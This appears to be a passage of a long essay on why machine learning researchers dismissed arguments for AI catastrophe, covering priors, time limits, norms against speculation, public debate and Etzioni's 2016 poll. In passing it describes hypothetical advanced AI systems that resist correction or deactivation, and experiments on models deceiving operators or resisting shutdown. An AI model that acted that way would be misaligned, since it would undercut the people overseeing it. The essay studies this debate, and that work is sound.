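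Suppose a researcher starts by giving AI catastrophe one chance in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999. She hears an argument and assigns it a likelihood ratio of 10. Her odds become 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10 ÷ 1,009, or about 1%. She is still about 99% sure that the argument's conclusion is false, even though she gave the argument substantial credit.

| Probability beforehand | After a likelihood ratio of 10 | After a likelihood ratio of 100 |
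|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Two researchers can therefore agree completely about how good an argument is and still disagree about whether to believe its conclusion. The one who started at 0.1% also has little incentive to search for the faulty step, because she is already nearly certain there is one. If a journalist asks why she isn't worried, she will probably mention what makes the conclusion sound absurd to her, since that is her actual reason, and it may not address any step of the argument.

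A likelihood ratio of 10 may be too high. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct, then reading the rebuttals and finding those obviously correct, and so on for several rounds. The cycle ended when he read other cranks, who were just as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. For someone in that position, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should keep their prior.

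The forecaster Nuño Sempere has made the related point that more effort goes into making the case for AI catastrophe than into answering it. Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose one attempt to build a persuasive case succeeds 50% of the time if the conclusion is true and 5% of the time if it's false. A persuasive case from a single attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If ten people each make an attempt and the public hears only the best one, the public hears a persuasive case 99.9% of the time if the conclusion is true and 40% of the time if it's false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.5, and the researcher who began at one in a thousand ends at about one in 400.

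Sempere's point is a good reason to discount the feeling of being persuaded, but a weaker reason to discount the argument itself, because a reader can examine its steps. Machine learning researchers are also better placed to do this than Alexander was with the Bronze Age, at least for the steps about what training produces. Part of the imbalance exists because people who think a risk is negligible seldom spend years writing about it.

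In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Fantl defends dismissing arguments even after examining their steps. He begins with a complaint that closely resembles the one about shallow rebuttals, that critics of a talk by the philosopher Richard Swinburne never engaged with his arguments. Fantl replies that people can often know an argument is misleading even after they have spent significant time with it, found each step compelling and failed to find a flaw. Everyone accepts this about trick proofs that 1 = 0. Fantl extends it to arguments on controversial questions in politics, religion and science, and says explicitly that lack of time isn't the reason for dismissing them.

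On Fantl's account, an argument has least force against people who can't reliably judge the kind of reasoning it uses, provided their own belief rests on something they can judge. Parts of this fit machine learning well. An engineer may be unable to assess a coherence argument from decision theory but know from daily experience how her networks behave. But her experience is with present networks, and the core arguments are about systems that nobody had built when she formed her view. Fantl also requires that she *know* the conclusion is false, which is plausible for 1 = 0 but much harder to claim about the long-run effects of a technology that is still changing.

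### Ignoring a 1% chance of extinction

A low prior explains disbelief better than it explains indifference. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should tell journalists that she doesn't expect one. But a 1% chance that AI kills everyone is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, and people take precautions against far smaller dangers. If she has done this calculation, we'd expect her to say something like "probably not, but somebody should look into it".

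Richards and colleagues answer that this argument repeats Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it was rational to believe in God because disbelief carried some chance, however small, of eternal damnation. They object that an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument would settle every question about priorities in advance. Someone who accepted Pascal's wager would become a monk, and someone who accepted the AI version would want to outlaw advanced chips or bomb data centres.

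They suspect that most AI researchers would reject measures such as bombing data centres, and infer that "at some level" these researchers regard extinction as a distant likelihood. That inference is shaky, since a researcher might oppose bombing because she thinks the risk is tiny or that bombing would make things worse, or because she has never thought about the matter.

The reply about infinite losses is right for tiny probabilities, such as one in a trillion, where nobody can defend the number and anyone could demand any sum by making up a story. It is much weaker at 1%, where ordinary finite arithmetic is enough to weigh the risk. Many people worried about AI catastrophe agree. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used to think that most supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation associated with Yudkowsky, relied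 on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Yet MIRI coined the phrase "Pascal's Mugging" for such arguments and consistently opposed them.

Richards and colleagues also compare AI to an asteroid strike, a known risk to humanity on which governments spend relatively little. Russell's asteroid was certain to arrive in 2069, while theirs is only possible, so each comparison assumes its author's view of the probability. Impacts as large as the one that ended the dinosaurs happen about once in a hundred million years, which is a chance of one in a million per century. A 1% risk of AI catastrophe would be ten thousand times larger, and astronomers do search for asteroids.

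Richards and colleagues want some research on low-probability extinction events to continue, and argue only that AI extinction shouldn't be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They worry that making it one would draw money, laws and attention away from surveillance, bias and the effect of AI on workers. This position is coherent for someone with a low prior, but it doesn't explain why so many researchers never looked at the arguments at all. Limited time is one possible reason, since a 1% risk might deserve some researchers' time but not every researcher's.

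### Deciding what to read

Nobody can examine every alarming claim, so people need a rule for screening. A simple one is to read if

*p* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that reading will change what you do, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *C* is the cost of reading.

Suppose a researcher who works on image recognition is considering a long book about superintelligence that would take her ten hours to read. She thinks there's a 2% chance that it would change what she works on, and that the change would be worth 300 hours of her present work. The expected benefit is 2% × 300 = 6 hours, so she doesn't read the book. If a colleague she respects had recommended it, she might put the chance at 5%, and the expected benefit of 15 hours would justify reading it. She might also read a two-hour summary that was only half as likely as the book to change her plans, since its expected benefit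 would be 1% × 300 = 3 hours.

Krueger reaches much the same conclusion without the algebra. He thinks researchers may be right, on some level, not to spend time on the case. He doesn't think they should refuse to consider a well-made version from someone they respect, but he is undecided about whether they owe it any attention if they've only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

The rule gives a very different answer if *B* includes benefits to other people. Suppose the researcher would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a billion by changing her work. That would save eight lives on average, so a 2% chance of it would save 0.16 of a life on average, which is well worth ten hours of reading. But advocates of other causes can produce similar calculations. If fifty of them each asked for ten hours, she would spend three months of full-time work reading. She has to choose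 among them before she has read any, and the quick cues help her do that.

Krueger's eight cues are that the people raising the concern are outsiders, that opponents of new technology have usually been wrong, that nobody can describe a concrete way for the disaster to happen, that it's straight out of science fiction, that nobody can test it, that it's too extreme, that it doesn't match a researcher's own experience, and that it's too far off. Most of these would make poor rebuttals, but they are respectable reasons for not reading about the concern. A researcher who skipped the argument because of one of these cues will naturally repeat it when she has to explain herself, and her listeners will hear "it's science fiction" as a claim about whether the argument is sound.

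Some cues lead to substantive replies. A researcher who says that she controls "the very substrate" on which the machine runs is giving a reason to doubt the control step, and asking for a concrete way that things could go wrong comes close to giving such a reason. But the cue about outsiders relies on other people's opinions, or their absence, so a researcher who uses it is partway to herding. Richards and colleagues remark that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. A busy person can screen the topic most easily by noticing that nobody in the laboratory is reading about superintelligence.

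Krueger wrote the cues in the voice of someone with very limited exposure to the subject, and some readers disliked them. One, who described themselves as a fairly senior safety researcher, complained that several were deliberate straw men. The same thread contains a more sympathetic version of the cue about testing: good work is much easier with quick feedback, which isn't available when a problem allows only one attempt. That consideration kept one participant away from AI safety for years.

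A low prior and a shortage of time also interact, because the prior affects *p*. Someone who starts at 0.1%, and would change her work only if she thought the risk was at least 5%, needs an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 53. If she doubts that any book contains one, *p* is close to zero, and she wouldn't read the book even if she had a free weekend. Someone who starts at 3% might need only a modest argument, and would read the book if she had the time.

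### Karnofsky's search for the experts' reasons

Karnofsky had a practical interest in why experts dismissed the case, because his organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding whether to fund work on the problem. Karnofsky (2016) recalls in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he came across the idea in 2007, and that the most important question for him was why so few people with relevant-seeming expertise were concerned. He guessed that they had strong reasons not to be and were "simply not bothering to engage".

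He even had a guess at the unstated reason. In a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that he suspected future AI would work as a "tool" and that MIRI was wrong to assume it would be an "agent". He was denying the goal-directedness step of the core arguments. MIRI's supporters didn't have good answers when he raised this idea, and his friends in technical fields often found it intuitive. When he published a long critique of MIRI in 2012, he still believed that some community of computer scientists had very strong arguments against supporting its work.

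In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked in AI. He got the sense that their colleagues were largely uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, thought it was a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

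Instead, the book drew much positive attention, and Russell agreed that there was a real problem. The researchers who did criticise the book didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none that he saw used his distinction between tools and agents. His friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After reports from a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he decided that he had been wrong to guess that there were hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise", because the problem mixed technical and social questions and didn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science.

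This was a better test than collecting quotations, because the guess could have turned out wrong. If experts had strong objections but had been too busy to state them, a famous book was the occasion to do so. But Karnofsky himself judged whether the published criticisms were any good, and much of his evidence about researchers' opinions came through friends. He had also become an advocate by the time he wrote, though he still called people who held his old view reasonable.

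His findings fit the limited-time explanation well, because researchers can't have weighed and rejected points that were new to them. His conclusion about expertise also explains why so many of them, following the screening rule, would not have read the arguments, since the question was nobody's job. But in the same sentence as the lack of interest, he mentions a fear of seeming unserious, which fits reputational herding instead. His story is good evidence against the idea that experts had quietly refuted the case, but at least two of the other explanations remain possible.

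### What study should do

Limited time and low prior plausibility lead to different expectations about what happens when a researcher studies the arguments. If she had dismissed the case only because she was busy, study should change her opinion, often by a lot. She might start at 10%, decide the argument deserves a likelihood ratio of 10, and end at 53%, or she might find a serious flaw in the bad-goals step and end near zero. In both cases she would also stop giving shallow replies, because she could now respond to the argument's specific steps.

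A researcher with a very low prior should stay close to it. She might learn to describe the core arguments accurately, concede that they're cleverer than she had thought, and go from 0.1% to 1%. She would look unmoved in a yes-or-no survey on whether she expected a catastrophe, but a survey of probabilities would detect the change, which in odds is as large as the other researcher's. One commenter on *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* sounds like this. The commenter knew the arguments but still found six of the eight cues quite compelling, and treated them as evidence about the conclusion, saying that all six made them distinctly more sceptical.

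Study might leave people unmoved for reasons other than a low prior. Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *Can arguments change minds?*, notes that much empirical evidence suggests arguments are not very efficient at changing minds on any subject. A researcher who reads for ten hours and keeps her opinion may have a low prior, or she may simply respond to arguments as most people do. These explanations are easier to separate when study does change people's minds, because a very low prior makes a large change unlikely.

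Karnofsky is an awkward case for the test. He discussed the core arguments at length with their defenders and says he understood the basic logic, yet he stayed sceptical for years. Later evidence about other people and other arguments influenced him more than the core arguments had. He learned that the experts he was relying on had no hidden reply, and reading about the history of philanthropy and science led him to trust simple arguments with strange conclusions more than he used to. In effect, he raised his prior for that whole class of arguments.

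Comparing people who have studied the case with people who haven't, as surveys on familiarity tend to do, is also unreliable. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell on the reason. People who aren't convinced by the first round of arguments leave, the rest hear a second round, and so on. If a thousand people start and each of five rounds convinces 80% of those who hear it, about 410 people hear the fifth round and 328 accept it. Believers can then truthfully report that four-fifths of the people who heard every round agree with them, although two-thirds of the original thousand dropped out or disagreed.

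Trammell adds that each sceptic left at a particular step, and that most of the people who heard the answer to her objection thought it was good. Every sceptic would therefore seem to believers to have made an elementary mistake, whether or not the argument's conclusion was true. To find out how studying the arguments affects people's beliefs, someone would have to choose researchers at random and persuade them to hear all five rounds.

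### How much the dismissals should count

When a researcher dismisses an argument for catastrophe because of a low prior, outsiders should give the dismissal only as much weight as the reasons for that prior deserve. If she thinks catastrophe is improbable because she has trained many networks and understands their limits, she knows things most outsiders don't, and they should take that knowledge into account, especially about the next few years. But if her reason is that predictions of doom are usually wrong, outsiders can check that record themselves, and those who have already allowed for it shouldn't count it again because an expert mentions it.

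Dismissals based on screening deserve less weight than dismissals based on study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one alarming claim in 200 is correct, and that a researcher's quick cues reject 98% of incorrect claims and 60% of correct ones. The cues are useful to her, because only about 0.3% of the claims she rejects are correct. But her rejection is weak evidence about any particular claim, since she is only about 1.6 times as likely to reject an incorrect claim as a correct one. An outsider who gave a claim a 10% chance of being correct should lower that to about 6% after learning that she had screened it out. If she had instead studied the claim, using a method that rejected 90% of incorrect claims and 20% of correct ones, the outsider should lower it to about 2%. Further independent studies that rejected the claim would lower the figure again, but a hundred more researchers applying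 the same cues to the same headline would add almost nothing.

Some people go further and treat poor replies as evidence for the arguments for AI risk. A commenter on Noosphere89's post had hesitated to accept those arguments because they were complicated and a clever arguer might make a false conclusion sound true. Over about four years, the commenter read the critics' writing and was partly persuaded by how often they seemed not to understand or address the main points. That inference is sound if the critics had searched for the best objection and found nothing better, but critics who had never looked would have replied just as poorly whether the arguments were right or wrong.

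## The case for a disciplinary norm against speculation

Some researchers may have answered briefly because they thought nobody could yet say anything useful. Most machine learning papers propose a method and report how well it did in experiments. A researcher trained to work this way might treat any claim about machines that don't exist as outside her field. If a journalist asked her about extinction, she would say only that it's speculation.

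A researcher who replies that nobody can test whether a superhuman system would have bad goals may be right, but that doesn't make bad goals less likely. Her reply is therefore shallow in the sense used here. A norm against speculation produces such replies directly, whereas herding produces them only if researchers pass on a conclusion without the reasons for it.

A norm against speculation is also consistent with what computer scientists published. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that computer science "has not had a culture of evaluating, in written publications," the harm new technologies might do. It also says that no known technical research agenda explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. But the same gap would exist if researchers had been too busy to write about the risk or had not believed in it.

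### Where the reticence came from

In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April 2023, Krueger uses the field's history to explain why researchers dismissed the worry about AI catastrophe. AI winters had come in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Krueger says that by 2012, after several cycles of hype, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the old worry again, he says, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their fears science fiction. He adds that people often dismiss the concern because no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

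The AI winters plausibly made researchers reticent. Someone who talked about human-level machines in 2005 would have sounded like the people whose promises had lost the field its funding. But Krueger gives a participant's impression in a short magazine article, and he doesn't compare researchers who lived through the winters with those who arrived later. Many of those who dismissed the catastrophe arguments in the 2010s must have learned their caution second-hand.

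The norm against speculation may also have an older source. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says that scientists since the 1960s have tended to embrace a "value-free ideal" that limits how far they bring social and ethical questions into their work. Computer scientists could have absorbed this ideal even if there had been no AI winters.

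If the AI winters caused the norm, we should expect researchers to be at least as wary of predicting wonderful results as of predicting disasters, because the field got into trouble by promising too much. Krueger's remark about outsiders doesn't fit the norm so well, because under a rule about evidence, it shouldn't matter who is speaking.

### Engineers and philosophers

In a series of essays from 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasted two approaches to the risks of AI. People who take the Engineering approach study past and present systems for problems that are already serious or seem likely to grow. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Steinhardt began mostly with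 the Engineering approach, and he put the median machine learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about zero.

An engineer can accept a good part of the bad-goals step. Social media recommender systems already optimize for measures that are poor substitutes for what people want, and this may get worse as the systems improve. But she has no trend line from a flawed news feed to a future as bad as an empty universe, so she doesn't accept the rest of the step.

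A philosopher imagines a system that could achieve almost any goal and asks how likely it is that people gave it exactly the right one. Because of instrumental convergence, she also expects the system to resist anyone who tries to correct a mistake in its goal. She expects this only from systems much more capable than existing ones, so it doesn't bother her if existing systems show no sign of it. An engineer finds that suspicious, because it means no observation of existing systems could count against the argument.

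Steinhardt thinks most machine learning researchers underrate Philosophy, and he argues this mostly on empirical grounds. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he lists times when greater scale brought new behaviour. The language model GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained it to work that way. Its score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 for a version with 100 million parameters to 25 for one with 400 million. Researchers also trained networks on logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 steps the networks were perfect on the training examples but failed on new ones, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect on both. Anyone extrapolating from the first thousand steps would have predicted failure. Steinhardt calls pure trend extrapolation "self-defeating", since one of the trends is that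 surprises have become more common.

Steinhardt admits that selection and recency may have biased his list. One reader made the more serious objection that all of his evidence came from Engineering and none of it showed that philosophers predict such jumps any better. Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming they do. He guessed that the default in machine learning is 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended something closer to an even split. His examples give engineers a reason to be less confident that the future will resemble the present, but they don't show which thought experiment to believe.

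### Two ways to be conservative

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. He saw that if the splitting also released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep this from Germany, so he asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to speak to Enrico Fermi. Fermi's response was "Nuts!", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

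Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. According to Szilard, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

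They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what to do. At those odds, a precaution that works is worth taking if the harm it prevents is more than ten times its cost. But no physicist would publish a finding that was 90% likely to be false, however much was at stake. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio applies the story to AI and credits Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, with the distinction between caution in inquiry and caution in decisions. A journalist who asks a researcher about extinction may want either a finding or advice. "There's no evidence for that" could be a good answer if the journalist wants a finding, but a bad one if the journalist wants advice.

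Fermi's "Nuts!" was as shallow as any reply that calls AI catastrophe science fiction. But he had thought of the chain reaction independently, had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington, and went on to run his own experiment, so he was neither ignorant of the idea nor copying a colleague's verdict. He dismissed it in one word even though he gave it a 10% chance. This is a single anecdote, told by the man who turned out to be right, but it should make us cautious about inferring what a researcher thinks from a short reply.

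People who worry about AI tend to tell the story as a criticism of Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks where Fermi got his 10%. That's a fair question, and Szilard doesn't record an answer.

The rest of Szilard's account makes Fermi's habits look better, though. Szilard had been looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and in December 1938 he gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Otto Hahn's experiments on uranium revived the idea within weeks. Szilard then borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, took one afternoon to detect the neutrons. Fermi's experiment detected them too. Nobody has a similarly quick test of whether a superhuman AI system would overpower people, and running the full test could cause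 the disaster.

### What the norm keeps out

The norm has a good defence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimating the probability of risk from AGI isn't meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but people who forecast extinction get no such correction, so a vivid scenario and a confident manner can have more influence than they should. Even the online version of Krueger's article, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, calls existential risk "admittedly more speculative" than concerns such as bias.

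Some researchers objected on similar grounds when AI Impacts surveyed the field about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part, and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it's important to know whether researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey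 should cover it.

Van Erven has a point about the survey, but his complaint about a missing mechanism wouldn't apply to the core arguments, which name instrumental convergence. Critics can still call that mechanism unproven or wrong. Dietterich's position is more constructive because he wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. A researcher who followed his version of the norm would treat speculation as something to investigate.

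The norm's main drawback is that it hides dangers that are new or hard to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor in order to disagree with them, and gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine good flights are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem, as Laplace's rule would still give the tenth about a 9% chance of failure. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher of science Huw Price draws a broader lesson from the same disaster, arguing that the larger the possible damage, the less probable a risk needs to be before people take it seriously. He thinks a *Nature* editorial that year ignored this when it dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about AI.

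Price's rule can't be used to choose which of many untested disasters to investigate. And a lack of experimental evidence counts against a danger only if experiments would have revealed the danger by now. In 2015 no system was capable enough to seriously resist its operators, so researchers would have seen nothing alarming whether the core arguments were right or wrong.

### Endorsing the norm or fearing it

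A researcher who sticks to experiments because she thinks untested claims mislead people isn't herding, even if all her colleagues do the same, since she would do so if she worked alone. One who would like to discuss extinction but keeps quiet because colleagues might think her unserious is close to reputational herding. Many people probably pick up the norm from a supervisor before they have thought about it and come to agree with it later. The test for herding is whether they would still follow the norm if nobody disapproved of breaking it.

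One way to test for such a norm is to check whether the same people also refuse to speculate about AI's benefits. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. Only about 10% of papers effectively opted out. Even among theory papers, whose authors could write that the requirement didn't apply, 75% included something. So most authors would speculate at least a little when a conference told them to, though the average statement was only 169 words long.

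The statements tended to be positive, containing synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Nanayakkara and her co-authors read 300 of them and found that some described only benefits. Other authors wrote that the consequences were difficult to discuss because they would depend on how people used the work. Someone who sincerely held the norm might respond this way.

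This is weak evidence of a double standard. A word count can't distinguish "negative effects are likely" from "we foresee no negative effects". Authors also have an interest in promoting their own papers, and the uses of a better medical scanner are much less speculative than human extinction. Most importantly, the statements don't show which of their authors had dismissed the case for catastrophe. A proper test would examine how the same people treat both subjects.

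Bengio's memoir suggests that he was one such individual. He recalls that before 2023 he focused on the good AI could do, and that it seemed obvious to him that society would benefit greatly well before anyone reached human-level AI. He thought existential concerns deserved some attention but would matter only in the distant future. He was evidently willing to speculate about AI's future when he expected good outcomes. But he explains such attitudes mainly by people's wish to see their own work as good, and says little about colleagues' disapproval. A double standard would therefore count against the norm without showing that anyone had herded.

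A norm against speculation can explain replies that say "we can't know" much better than replies that say "it won't happen". If nobody can test a claim about superhuman machines, nobody can test its denial either, so someone who follows the norm consistently should say that she doesn't know. LeCun instead says that extinction fears are wrong, which is a prediction about machines nobody has built. The norm forbids that prediction as clearly as it forbids predictions of doom.

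Another clue is how researchers treat experiments on a disreputable subject. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes a "reputation trap" around cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can occur near room temperature. Scientists who approach the subject with an open mind risk their standing. Two Swedish physicists reported that a journal's editors wouldn't send their paper for review. At a 2017 workshop Price helped organise, researchers described similar experiences in several fields, including AI risk.

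If colleagues only wanted evidence, they would welcome a careful experiment on a strange topic. Columbia University gave Szilard three months to do his, although he suspected that his idea seemed "a little too fantastic to be entirely respectable". If colleagues shun the experiment as well, they object to the topic. Cold fusion is an uncomfortable example of such shunning, because most physicists still reject it and may well be right. Price acknowledges that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded.

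The two kinds of researcher should also behave differently in private. One who endorses the norm should be as unwilling to speculate there as in public, while one who merely fears disapproval should speculate freely among friends she trusts.

### Once there are experiments

Once researchers can test for the feared behaviours, such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown, the norm no longer gives those who endorse it a reason to stay out of the discussion. This had begun to happen by October 2023, when *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* assessed the empirical evidence for misaligned goals and power-seeking and described a growing evidence base for some aspects of the argument.

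If the norm was the main cause of shallow replies, the replies should become longer and more technical after new experiments. Critics would ask whether an artificial setup had made bad behaviour likely, and some would repeat the tests on other models. They might still reject the case for catastrophe, but people who have read the results should become less likely to dismiss it as "science fiction". Opinion should also shift when results appear. If it shifted mainly when a famous colleague spoke up, without new data, that would look more like herding.

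Results from today's systems may reveal little about superhuman ones, so some researchers could reasonably remain unconvinced by them. But they could use the same reason to dismiss any result. A researcher who says in advance which finding would change her mind, and keeps to it, is following a rule about evidence. If she raises the standard after each experiment, the norm against speculation explains her behavior less well, unless she can point to a flaw in the experiment.

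Until there are relevant experiments, a dismissal that rests on the norm should barely change an outsider's view of the core arguments, because the researcher would say "that's speculation" whether they were right or wrong. The outsider does learn from her that nobody has run a decisive test. Her opinion of an experiment deserves much more weight, because she is trained to judge experiments.

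## The case for the adversarial setting of public debate

A researcher may have a good objection to one of the core arguments and never state it in public. An op-ed has room for one or two points, and most of its readers have never heard of instrumental convergence, so a writer who wanted to dispute it would spend half the piece explaining it. She probably knows her opponents' views from headlines. She may also feel that outsiders are attacking her field, and so care more about reassuring readers than about finding the faulty step in the argument. A well-informed researcher and an ignorant one could therefore easily write the same article.

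This explanation covers only why her published reasons differ from her actual ones, and leaves open how she formed her opinion. If it's right, she should argue better when she has more space, a more expert audience or an opponent who knows the subject.

### Answering the headlines

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. As a blogger pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), its signatories included LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award. The letter was mild, but some outlets covered it with alarming headlines. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a journalist attacked CNET and BBC News for running such headlines over stories that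 quoted none of the researchers behind the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence" and that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us".

Researchers then had to answer the coverage. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked Bengio whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", a phrase of Elon Musk's. Bengio said that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe, and that journalists like to tell a story in which someone in a garage has an amazing idea and then we have AI. This is a good answer to the question, but someone who accepts all three steps of the core arguments could agree with all of it. Bengio gave a better answer about self-improvement, saying that machines improve very slowly, in specialised ways, from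 millions of examples, which is a reason to doubt the fast route to a takeover. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio said "Absolutely", though he worried more about misuse.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote an op-ed the same month as the open letter. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, quotes him as saying that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people is "purely science fiction". That alone would be a shallow rebuttal, but Littman also argued that runaway intelligence would run into the limits of Moore's law and the difficulty of certain computational problems. If he's right, it would be harder for machines to get far enough ahead of people to overpower them.

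So some rebuttals that seemed shallow were decent rebuttals of a different claim, or came with better arguments that nobody repeated. But this is only a partial excuse. Bostrom's book was already out, and the research document that accompanied the open letter explained that a system pursuing a task would naturally avoid anything that stopped it, such as people deactivating it. Researchers who signed the letter therefore had a short statement of instrumental convergence available to them. Those who answered the headlines and let readers think they had answered the underlying argument either missed the difference or didn't mind it.

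### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and offered a poll of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American AI association sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it.

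Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 6 chose ten to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never". Etzioni treated more than 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so by his count 74 of the 80 agreed with him.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni hadn't asked whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about this, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the most prominent worried researchers as evidence that researchers weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

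Their more important complaint was that Etzioni hadn't addressed the book's case. Readers had responded to Bostrom's explanation of why a superintelligent system might have arbitrarily bad effects, and why people should start work on the problem well in advance. Bostrom had written that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. The complaint seems right, because the poll, like Ng's comparison with Mars, was about timing and didn't address any of the three steps. But many newspaper readers thought that dangerous AI was imminent, and the poll was a reasonable answer to them.

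The setting also affected Dafoe and Russell's reply. They spent most of it on the poll's design and on who had misrepresented whom, and gave the argument for worrying about AI a few sentences near the end. Etzioni then apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said of the remaining disagreements that "time will tell". The exchange ended more politely than it began, but Etzioni had still not said which step of the argument he rejected.

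He had disputed the goal-directedness step elsewhere. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reproduces part of an earlier op-ed in which he wrote that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared an AI acting for its own purposes to a calculator making its own calculations. This doesn't answer Grace's point that people will pay for systems that pursue goals. In an interview with Inverse, he also granted that malevolent AI is "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. Anyone who judged him by the 2016 article alone would have underestimated him.

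But Etzioni kept returning to timing. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a later article in which he listed warning signs that should appear before human-level AI, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He had chosen the subject of that article himself and still wrote about timing, so it was probably his real reason for not worrying, not one the format had forced on him.

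### A field to defend

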